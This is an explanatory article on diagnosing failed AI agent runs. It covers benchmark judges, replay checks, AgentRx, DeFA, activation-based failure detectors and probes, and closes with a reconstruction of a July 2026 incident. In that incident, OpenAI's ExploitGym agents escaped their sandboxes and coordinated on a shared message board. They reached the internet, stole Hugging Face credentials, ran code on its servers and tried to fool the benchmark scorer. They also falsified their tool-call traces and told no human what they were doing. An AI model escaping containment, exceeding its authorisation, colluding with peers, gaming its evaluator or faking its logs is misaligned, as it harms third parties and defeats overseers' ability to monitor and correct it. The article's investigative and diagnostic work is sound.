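Judges score poorly on τ-bench partly because they look for a different step from the one the benchmark labels. On airline runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for the original mistake. When Naagarajan and Streif told a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label belongs where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% for the smaller Llama agent and from 5% to 31% for the larger one, though it still didn't beat the rule. A developer would often rather know the original mistake than where the agent gave up, so an answer that this benchmark marks as wrong can be more useful.

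### Checking a decisive step by replay

A program can verify some decisive steps without anyone's opinion. τ-bench supplies an answer key for every task, listing the write calls that a correct run would make. Because success depends on the final state of the database, Naagarajan and Streif could use this key to replay failed runs:

1. They applied the correct write calls to a fresh copy of the database and saved a hash of the result as the target.
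2. On another fresh copy, they repeated the failed run's actions up to a certain step.
3. From there, they applied the correct calls that were still outstanding and checked whether the hash matched the target.
4. They did this for every step. The decisive step is the agent's first write call after which the correct calls can no longer reach the target.

For instance, if an agent cancels a ticket that the airline can't reinstate, the check succeeds just before the cancellation and fails just after it. Replay would find no decisive step in the airline run about the $686, because the refused call changed nothing.

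Replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 (11%) of 596 failed runs by the smaller Llama model. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, it was 63% in retail and 87% in telecom. On coding tasks, it was 8% or 52%, depending on what the researchers counted as a successful repair.

When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures where the step that caused them had been verified, the positional rules lost their advantage. The best rule was correct in 44% of 38 such runs, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. These runs must have been very short for random guessing to do so well, so the sample is useful for testing the positional rules but not for comparing judges.

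Replay is also a narrower test than the counterfactual definition. It checks whether someone with the answer key could still have finished the task, so it finds only damage that nobody can undo. If an agent misreads the fare rules in its second step and then gives up, replay finds no decisive step, even though correcting the second step might have made the run succeed. The other 530 failures may therefore have had causes that a developer could find and fix.

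### Runs with several errors

Many failed runs contain more than one mistake. TRAIL, a set of 143 agent traces in which people marked the errors, averages four errors per trace, and 81% of the traces have more than one. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, or almost seven per run.

The counterfactual definition can fail to identify a decisive step in such cases. Suppose an agent books the wrong date and also charges the wrong card. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the other, so the run has no decisive step, even though both mistakes are obvious. When correcting either of two mistakes would be enough, as in lines 5 and 6 of the airline run, the definition gives an answer only because researchers agreed to take the earliest.

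Annotators also disagree about which step caused a failure. The 44 Magentic-One runs come from Who&When, so two teams have labelled them, and the teams chose the same step in only 16 runs. Some of this disagreement arises because the teams used different definitions. Still, a judge that reproduced one team's labels perfectly would score 36% against the other's, so differences of a few points between methods on Who&When mean little.

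*Who&When Pro* describes a larger benchmark that avoids this problem by planting the mistake. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts an error, so its creators know where each failure began. Deng and colleagues tested judges on 300 of the text-only runs among its 12,326 failed runs. After reading the whole trace, GLM-5.2 named the correct step in 70% of them, compared with 18% on Who&When. Clean labels may account for much of this gap, but planted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own. Deng and colleagues don't report how well a rule based only on a step's position would do on these runs, so it's unclear how much of the 70% comes from reading the trace.

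*AgenTracer* labelled failed runs by replaying them with corrections and by inserting faults, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the results. In Naagarajan and Streif's audit, this model identified the correct step in 37% of the short Who&When runs, or 43% when also given the task's answer, clearly beating the positional rules. On the long runs it reached 21%, which wasn't a reliable improvement over always naming the last step.

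### Checking rules at every step

A judge that reads a long trace has to notice by itself that a number in one step contradicts a tool result in another. AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built at Microsoft, first looks for such contradictions with explicit rules:

1. It converts the log into a common format.
2. It derives general rules from the descriptions of the tools and from the company's policy. For example, a call may need certain arguments.
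3. At each step, it adds rules that apply only to this run, based on the request and on what has happened so far.
4. It checks the rules. Each has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. Ordinary code checks statements about structured data, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks those that need interpretation.
5. It records every violation with the step number and the evidence.
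6. An LLM judge reads the trace, the list of violations and a checklist of failure types. It picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and it can overrule the list.

In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that counts the available options in the tool's result and compares that count with the agent's message. For the airline run, a useful rule would require any message announcing a refund to come after a tool result that shows the same refund. Line 6 would violate this rule, and the judge would then have to work back to line 5.

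Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on their 115 labelled runs. Besides the Magentic-One runs, these include 29 from the retail part of τ-bench and 42 from Flash, an agent system that diagnoses recurring incidents in live services. They report that AgentRx improved on existing methods by 23.6 percentage points in finding the critical step.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the rules. Before adding any, Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 their list of failure types and the procedure their human annotators had followed. With these alone, GPT-5 found the correct step in 32% of the τ-bench runs, compared with 17% for the best of the Who&When prompts. Mistral-Small-24B also improved when Naagarajan and Streif explained their convention to it, so telling a judge exactly what to look for seems to be an easy first step.

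In Deng and colleagues' comparison on Who&When, AgentRx was only 1 to 7 points better than halving and found the correct step in 36% to 40% of runs. Who&When's labels follow a different definition from the one AgentRx uses, which may have put AgentRx at a disadvantage. On *Who&When Pro*, AgentRx was no better overall than a judge that reads the whole trace.

AgentRx isn't among the ten results that Naagarajan and Streif corrected for position, but their figures allow an estimate. Always naming the second step in the short Who&When runs and the ninth in the long ones would be correct in about 22% of all 184 runs, and AgentRx scores 14 to 18 percentage points higher. A positional rule would be a particularly useful comparison on Barke and colleagues' own benchmark, because half of its 42 Flash runs have three steps or fewer, so a random guess is often correct.

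### Following information back to its source

Another approach starts from how steps depend on each other. If a wrong answer used a number from an earlier step, that step may have caused the error, and so may whatever supplied the number to it. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, automates this search.

DeFA first draws a graph of the run in which each step is a point and each arrow shows that a later step depends on an earlier one. Some arrows come from how the agents communicate, such as those from a tool call to its result or from an instruction to the agent that carries it out. A language model works out the rules for drawing these arrows from the message format, and ordinary code applies them. Other arrows depend on the meaning of the text, such as when one step uses a value that another retrieved, and the language model has to find these directly.

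A language model then uses this graph to list the steps that could have contributed to the failure. For each step, it traces where the faulty information came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it. Finally, an LLM judge compares the listed steps, assessing whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether the run would then have succeeded, which is the counterfactual definition again. If the run is long, DeFA divides it into segments and analyzes each one in full alongside summaries of the others.

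In one Who&When run, for example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in the top ten of two rankings.

1. In step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with the domestic ranking. *Demon Slayer* was tenth, just above *Wonder Woman 1984*.
2. In step 16, another agent compared the rankings. It left out *Demon Slayer* and treated *Wonder Woman 1984* as part of the top ten.
3. In step 19, the system gave the answer as five films. The correct answer was six.

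The wrong number appears in step 19, but that step only repeats an earlier result. The table in step 12 was correct, so the mistake must be in step 16, which produced a wrong comparison from correct information. Both DeFA and the annotators identified step 16.

On Who&When as a whole, DeFA found the correct step in 49% to 53% of runs, 8 to 10 percentage points more than the best of seven other methods using the same model. Tracing the effects of mistakes appears to be important to its accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed the arrows that show how a mistake spread, but gave the judge the same suspects and evidence, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 53% to 40%.

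None of the seven other methods was a positional rule. By the same estimate as for AgentRx, DeFA scores 27 to 31 points above a positional rule, which is too much for position to explain. But on runs of 33 steps or more, DeFA was correct only 17% of the time, and always naming the ninth step is correct on 13% of the long Who&When runs. The two figures cover slightly different sets of runs, but they give little evidence that DeFA has skill on long traces, which are the ones people would most like a program to read for them.

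Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses help an agent improve, which matters more to a developer than agreement with a label. They used Trace2Skill, a program that analyzes an agent's past runs and rewrites its instructions for later tasks. Replacing Trace2Skill's analysis of failed runs with DeFA raised the agent's accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks by 6 to 15 points, depending on the model and the initial instructions. A gain of 6 tasks in 100 could be luck, but accuracy rose in all four settings. Diagnoses can apparently be useful even if they don't always name the step that an annotator would have chosen.

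### Changing a step and running it again

AgentRx and DeFA both end with a judge's opinion about a hypothetical run. Sometimes a developer can carry out that run. *DoVer* (2025) treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the run. The system divides the log into separate attempts at the task, proposes a cause for the failure, changes the suspected step and runs the agents again from that point. If the change doesn't help, the hypothesis was probably wrong, or the run had another fatal mistake.

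To restart a run from the middle, the harness must save checkpoints, which are copies of everything the run needs to continue. *DoVer* reports that adding them to two existing agent systems took considerable engineering work. The tests covered web searches and mathematics problems with GPT-4o and Qwen3. Part of the analysis relied on an LLM to judge how much progress a changed run had made.

Running an agent again is harder when its tools affect the outside world. A repeated refund call could pay an airline's customer twice, so the rerun needs a test copy of the airline's systems. Replaying saved tool results is safer, but it stops working once the corrected agent makes a call that the original agent never made.

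Positional lift doesn't suit this kind of test, because the result is a repaired run rather than a match with a label. A better comparison is to rerun the agent from the same checkpoint without the change, since agents vary between attempts and some failed runs would succeed the second time anyway. If 30% of unchanged reruns succeed, a single success after a change is weak evidence. Five successes out of five would be strong evidence, because unchanged reruns would achieve that in only about one of every 400 sets of five.

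Changing the last step instead of the suspected one would be another useful comparison. If both changes make the run succeed equally often, the test hasn't shown that the suspected step matters more than the last one, although the developer now has two places to make a repair.

### Diagnosing one failed run

A developer with a single failed run can combine these methods by hand. The studies above give some support for each part of the following procedure, but none tested it as a whole.

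1. **Compare the final state with the request.** Look in the affected systems and write down every difference. In the airline run, the booking still has the old flight and the card has received no refund.

2. **Find the write call that should have made each change.** It may be missing, it may have failed, or it may have had the wrong arguments. In the airline run, the call in line 5 should have made both changes, and it failed. If the call is missing, start from the point where the agent stopped working on the task.

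3. **Follow the problem backwards.** At each step, compare what went in with what came out. If the input was already wrong, go to the step that supplied it. If the input was right and the output was wrong, the step is a suspect. The amount of $686 in line 5 is correct, since the old tickets cost $1,412 and the new ones $726. The agent's mistake was to ask for a refund that its account couldn't pay.

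4. **Read the full input of the suspected model call.** If the airline's instructions never mentioned that the account can't pay refunds, the agent had no way of knowing this in line 5. The cause is then in the instructions, and blaming the step would lead to the wrong repair. The error message did reach the model before line 6, so the false confirmation is a separate mistake.

5. **Check the agent's claims against the tool results.** Do this for the whole run, since there may be several mistakes. Misread tool results are a good place to begin. They were the critical failure in about a third of Barke and colleagues' Flash and Magentic-One runs and a quarter of their τ-bench runs.

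6. **If the trace is long, ask an LLM judge for a shortlist.** Explain exactly what counts as the cause, and ask for several suspects with the evidence for each. In Deng and colleagues' test with GLM-5.2, the steps that DeFA considered at the end included the labelled one in 83% of runs, but its final choice was correct in only 53%. A shortlist can't be wrong as easily as a single answer, though it is useful only if it's short.

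7. **Test the suspects.** On a test copy of the systems, go back to the moment before the first suspect, correct that step alone and let the agent continue. Repeat this perhaps ten times, and run the agent ten times from the same point without the correction. If eight corrected runs succeed and only one uncorrected run does, the step mattered. If the correction makes no difference, try the next suspect, then two corrections together.

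8. **Record what the test showed.** The answer may be one step, several steps, or a fault in the instructions, tools or permissions that no correction to the agent's actions would fix. For the airline run, the developer would record two repairs. One is to tell the agent which refunds it can't pay. The other is to have the harness block a confirmation when the write call behind it has failed.

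## Do a model's internal activations show failures that the trace hides?

AgentRx, DeFA and the LLM judges all work from the text of a run. Someone who runs the model can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes from its input while producing each piece of output. These numbers reflect how the model has processed its input so far and can contain information that never appears in its answer.

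A failure that is hard to notice in the text of a trace may be easier to detect in the model's activations. But activations can't show whether a refund reached a card, because the model computes them from its input, which a good trace already contains.

### Distance from a normal run

Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that needs no examples of failed runs, unlike Advani's word-counting classifier. It works as follows:

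1. Collect runs that are known to have succeeded, for instance because somebody checked the database. The researchers call these trusted runs.
2. At each step, save the activation from the model's last layer just before the model starts to write. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. For each place in the list, calculate the mean and the standard deviation over the steps of all trusted runs.
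4. For each step of a new run, measure how far its activation is from the mean.
5. Give the run the score of its most unusual step, and flag it if that score is higher than, say, 90% of the trusted runs' scores.

The formula for the distance in step 4 is:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here hₜ is the activation at step t, a list of d numbers, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of those numbers in the trusted runs. The formula divides each number's difference from its mean by its standard deviation, squares the results, averages them and takes the square root. An ordinary step scores about 1. If every number in a step's activation is two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2. The run's score is the largest zₜ.

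The main test used 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B on τ-bench, of which only 64 succeeded. These are the AUROC values:

| Signal | Airline and retail | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity to trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

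The activations detect failures clearly better than transcript length and text similarity do, but their advantage over step count is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations and 0.652 to 0.777 for step count), and on the airline tasks the two signals perform almost equally well. Part of the activation score may also reflect length, since a longer run has more chances to contain one unusual step. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the activations' AUROC to 0.679.

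The score fell further on failures with no surface sign. Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes from several batches of runs. On these, the activations scored 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This is probably better than guessing, but it's weak where a detector is most needed.

The activations and the text sometimes exposed different failures. When the retail agent used the invented order number #W0000000, its call looked like a normal request, but its activation was far from the mean. Text similarity was better at flagging runs in which the agent immediately handed the customer to a person. However, text similarity's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o as the customer, while the activation score's AUROC rose slightly.

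In most of the τ-bench failures, the agent gave up. The closest test to a false success used seven sets of runs on arithmetic and finance questions, where a failure was a confident wrong answer. The AUROC on these runs ranged from 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the model and the questions.

### Most alerts concern good runs

A detector with a reasonable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculated the precision, the share of flagged runs that really failed, for a detector that flags 10% of good runs. It was 0.25 when 5% of all runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. Both figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. For 10,000 runs, the arithmetic is:

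| | 5% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 500 | 100 |
| Failed runs flagged | 316 | 63 |
| Good runs flagged | 950 | 990 |
| Precision | 316 / 1,266 = 0.25 | 63 / 1,053 = 0.06 |

The 63% comes from a detector that combines activations with tool errors and text similarity. Activations alone caught 56% of failures at the same false-alarm rate, which would give a precision of about 0.23 or 0.05.

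With a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of good runs, the combined detector still catches 58% of failures. In the first column, it would flag 288 real failures and raise 475 false alarms. A reviewer would read about 500 fewer runs than with the looser threshold, but would miss 28 more failures.

The detector is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to read than for stopping runs automatically. If 5% of runs fail, one in four flagged runs is a failure, compared with one in twenty runs picked at random. But the detector's measured rates come from a smaller batch of 165 runs with only 21 successes, so the 10% false-alarm rate is based on about two runs. A company would need many more successful runs to know how many alerts to expect.

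### Is there a single failure feature?

Earlier research found single directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones. If a single direction also separated failure from success, a monitor could track that direction alone, and researchers could try to work out what it represents.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for signs of failure in a model's activations using sparse dictionaries, which re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They trained 18 dictionaries, with between 256 and 28,672 features each, and searched for features that were active in more than 10% of failing steps but in fewer than 1% of trusted steps.

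The four main dictionaries contained only four such features in total, out of more than 30,000. The best single feature in each dictionary had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for the full distance. Randomly chosen directions did about as well as the learned features. Training some dictionaries on failing steps didn't help, so the difference seems to consist of many small shifts.

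An alert from this detector therefore shows that a step is unusual but not what is wrong with it. That step is also a poor guess at the cause. It matched the labelled step in only 12% to 53% of the Llama agents' failed runs, depending on the model and domain.

### Failing runs or difficult tasks?

A detector can also get a high AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved the easy task in nine of ten attempts and the hard task in one of ten. Suppose a detector gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a score of 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, even though its scores depend only on the task. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because every run has the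 same score.

The researchers applied this stricter comparison to activations from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with ten attempts at the same 500 coding tasks. They trained linear probes on activations from the first ten turns. These are simple classifiers that multiply each activation value by a learned weight and add up the results. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Laguna test had enough runs to make a true value above about 0.55 unlikely.

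*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much better early predictions. After the first round, its probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small Qwen models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early scores may reflect task difficulty. This is plausible because an agent has hardly done anything after one round. But in *Doomed from the Start*, the AUROC for one model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. Task difficulty is less able to explain this rise because the tasks stayed the same.

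Naagarajan and Streif's 0.787 also comes from comparing runs of different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty. However, their detector covers whole runs, so it could also pick up signs of failure that appear only late. On Laguna's coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that observable features such as message lengths and error words were near chance early in a run but reached 0.656 within tasks over complete runs. The 660 τ-bench runs appear to be four attempts at each of 165 tasks, so the same within-task comparison should be possible there.

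How well a detector works may also depend on the agent's ability. Across 17 models, observable features predicted failures better for weaker agents. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Llama 3.1 8B failed about nine in ten of its τ-bench runs, so a detector that works on it may do worse on a current agent.

Stopping a run early requires far better predictions than any of these early tests achieved. In a simulation with Laguna's recorded runs, a monitor increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Below that, it stopped too many runs that would have succeeded.

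### Finding the failing step with probes

For failure attribution, the activations can come from a model that reads the finished trace, even if a different model ran the agent. Zheng and colleagues had seven small open models read failed runs from Who&When and saved the activation at the last token of each step. They trained a linear probe on labelled runs to give the failing step a high score. On a new run, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

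With Qwen 7B, the probe found the correct step in 30 of the 63 short runs (47.6%). When the researchers showed the same model each run step by step and asked for the mistake, it answered correctly for only 8 (12.7%). The probe came within three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, the best commercial model on these runs.

This table shows how often each method found the correct step. "Prompt" is the best of three ways of asking the model, and grafting is an intervention explained below.

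| Model | Short: prompt | Short: grafting | Short: probe | Long: prompt | Long: grafting | Long: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24% | 38% | 37% | 11% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 21% | 33% | 44% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 14% | 30% | 48% | 7% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama 1B | 21% | 35% | 37% | 4% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 3B | 22% | 35% | 46% | 7% | 25% | 29% |
| Gemma 1B | 14% | 24% | 43% | 4% | 21% | 18% |
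| Gemma 4B | 11% | 22% | 44% | 7% | 18% | 21% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the failing step but don't output it. The comparison favors the probes, though, because they learned from labelled examples and the prompted models were given none. Giving the small models a few labelled examples in the prompt would be a fairer test.

The probes could also have learned where in a run the labels tend to be, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that activations strongly encode the length of a run. On the short runs, always naming the second step would be right 26% of the time. All seven probes beat that by at least 10 percentage points, so position probably isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker on the long runs, where the lowest-scoring probe got 5 of 28 right and always naming the ninth step would get about 4.

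The researchers also don't explain how they chose the probe whose score they report. They trained a separate probe at each of two places in every layer, and choosing the one that scored best on the test runs would make the results look better than they are.

### Grafting

A probe finds the failing step without changing the model's answer. Grafting tries to correct the answer by changing the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. It has four steps:

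1. On labelled runs, find up to five heads that put most of their attention on the failing step when the model is about to answer. Zheng and colleagues call these locator heads.
2. Find up to five writer heads, which contribute most to the step number in the model's answer.
3. On a new run, let each locator head vote for the step to which it pays most attention.
4. Add a signal to the writer heads that makes the winning step's number more likely, and let the model answer as usual.

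Grafting needs labels to choose the locator heads, but not to analyze a new run. For every model in the table, it found the correct step more often than the best prompt did, by 10 to 16 percentage points on the short runs and 4 to 18 on the long ones. There are only 28 long runs, so the gains there amount to one to five runs.

Some of the gains only made up for very poor prompting results. On the short runs, none of the prompted models beat the rule of always naming the second step, and the two Gemma models still didn't beat it after grafting. Grafting could also make a model worse at identifying the responsible agent. On the long runs, Qwen 7B named the correct agent 64% of the time when asked for the agent first and the step second, but only 32% with grafting.

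The paper doesn't report how often the locator heads' vote is correct by itself. If the vote is about as accurate as the grafted answer, a developer could use it and skip the fourth step.

### Attribution with fewer labels

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* independently supports using activations to find the failing step. Its method, SOAP, uses failed runs in which nobody has marked that step. SOAP runs them through an open model and averages the activations within each step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP looks for patterns that these steps share and gives a high score to any step that fits them poorly.

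The step with the highest score is often a consequence of the mistake, such as the last of several failed retries. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps each step depends on, and raises the scores of those earlier steps.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the correct step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best prompting method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP scored about 21 percentage points above the positional rules on both sets. Tracing the dependencies accounted for 8 points on the short runs but only 1 point on the long ones.

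The researchers did use some labelled runs, about 25 short and 12 long, to choose SOAP's layer, patterns and other settings. This is much less labelling than training a classifier usually takes.

### Who can use these methods

Naagarajan and Streif recommend a separate reference for each domain and a new one whenever the agent changes. Even changing how randomly the same model chose its words lowered the airline AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference raised it to 0.814. On one batch, results changed little when the reference had as few as five trusted runs, or when almost a third of its supposedly trusted runs had failed. Somebody still has to confirm that most of the reference runs succeeded, and an automatic check that can confirm success for every run makes the detector largely unnecessary.

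Most users of closed models can't obtain the activations. To attribute a failure, they can have an open model read the agent's trace, as SOAP does. To detect one, they have to rely on what they can observe. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) does this to predict failures while a web agent is still running.

Teams that run an open model don't have to store its activations in advance, because they can recompute them later by feeding the recorded tokens back into the same model, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did. A team that saves the exact input and output tokens and the model version can do this when a customer disputes a run.

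## What have the traces of real incidents shown?

Most studies of failure attribution use benchmark runs, so the researchers already know which runs failed. After a real incident, somebody has to notice that something went wrong and then find the runs responsible. One of the best-documented cases is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

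### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do.

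Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents could install software from a shared internal server, and some of those with impossible tasks discovered they could also leave each other messages there. Weaknesses in the server let them reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected to the benchmark.

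In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. None of the agents in the traces they searched told a human what was happening, and at most six considered it.

### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and reports that the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were and had contacted law enforcement.

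OpenAI took until 20 July to connect the breach to its own agents:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity by accounts connected to the internal server. OpenAI traced this to an ExploitGym run and began stopping such runs, but saw no link to Hugging Face.
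3. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them.
4. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account.
5. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

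The alarm on 19 July concerned a later attempt by agents to take over parts of OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI lists no alarm between 8 and 18 July, when its agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the attacker's actions but didn't know who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' traces but didn't know that they recorded an attack on another company.

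OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a scan of the internal network set off an alarm. The staff who investigated correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal server. This time, responders discovered that agents had made themselves administrators. The responders rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness and removed a shared login, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had internet access and a new message board.

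Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its staff read the alarms, unlike the traders at Knight Capital who ignored their e-mails, but the people in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. The repair removed only what Wu would call a trigger. The agents still had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a shared server.

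### Reading 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 traces with the agents' chains of thought. Many of these traces were millions of tokens long.

On their first visit, the investigators received only about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew random messages from the board and looked in these traces for the action that had posted each one. OpenAI repeated this check with more messages and estimated that the selected traces contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

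OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 traces, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues matched 99 to an agent in the enlarged set and 93 to the exact action. One miss in 100 suggests that between 95% and nearly 100% of the messages came from agents in the set. Anyone investigating an incident with hand-picked traces could use the same check.

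The traces also did not record when each action took place. The investigators had to rely on times that happened to appear in the traces, such as the output of a date command, and estimate the ones in between.

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading:

1. The investigators described one kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They did this for twelve kinds in total.
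2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the traces and listed the relevant entries, each with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5.
3. An agent running on the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and looked up their context.
4. This agent wrote a summary with its conclusions and the best examples.
5. The investigators checked some of the passages by hand.

They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

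GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect a very large LLM judge, and it made mistakes. It once missed a large amount of data for a draft graph, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. Its summaries also tended to reflect the agent's point of view. For example, one agent used stolen login details to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Advani's judges were similarly influenced by the agent's own account of events.

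GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that it lied in its analysis, though they didn't notice it doing so. Repeating some of the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed its traces to be shared outside the company.

The published accounts also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working sets of Hugging Face login details on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI writes that it found 14. This doesn't change the overall story, but it's a reason not to rely too heavily on any single number.

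Safety filters made both companies' traces harder to study. According to Elastic, a software company, Hugging Face wanted to use commercial language models to reconstruct the attack, but the models' filters blocked the evidence because it contained attack code. Hugging Face then used its own analysis agents and recovered about 17,600 actions. Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had none. A smaller company may not be able to get such a version during an emergency.

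### What did the agents want?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The first explanation was that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

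Part of their evidence comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. An analysis agent labelled every reason it found:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or the records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain login details or systems that all agents could use | 66 |
| See whether anything useful turned up | 44 |
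| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had both of the most common reasons, so the counts don't show which mattered more. The analysis agent also labeled each agent with a main reason, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. But the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two reasons hard to tell apart.

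The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal it. They didn't submit the calculated flags because a paper about the benchmark had led them to expect that the scorer would read their traces and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted those flags for full marks without attacking anyone.

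The traces also show that agents recognized the attack as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. One of them reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were also taking part in the attack.

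### Falsified traces

The agents expected the scorer to read their traces, so they looked for ways to falsify them. On 9 July, some added false text to the results of their tool calls. By 11 July, some could make the trace show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 traces, or about 7%.

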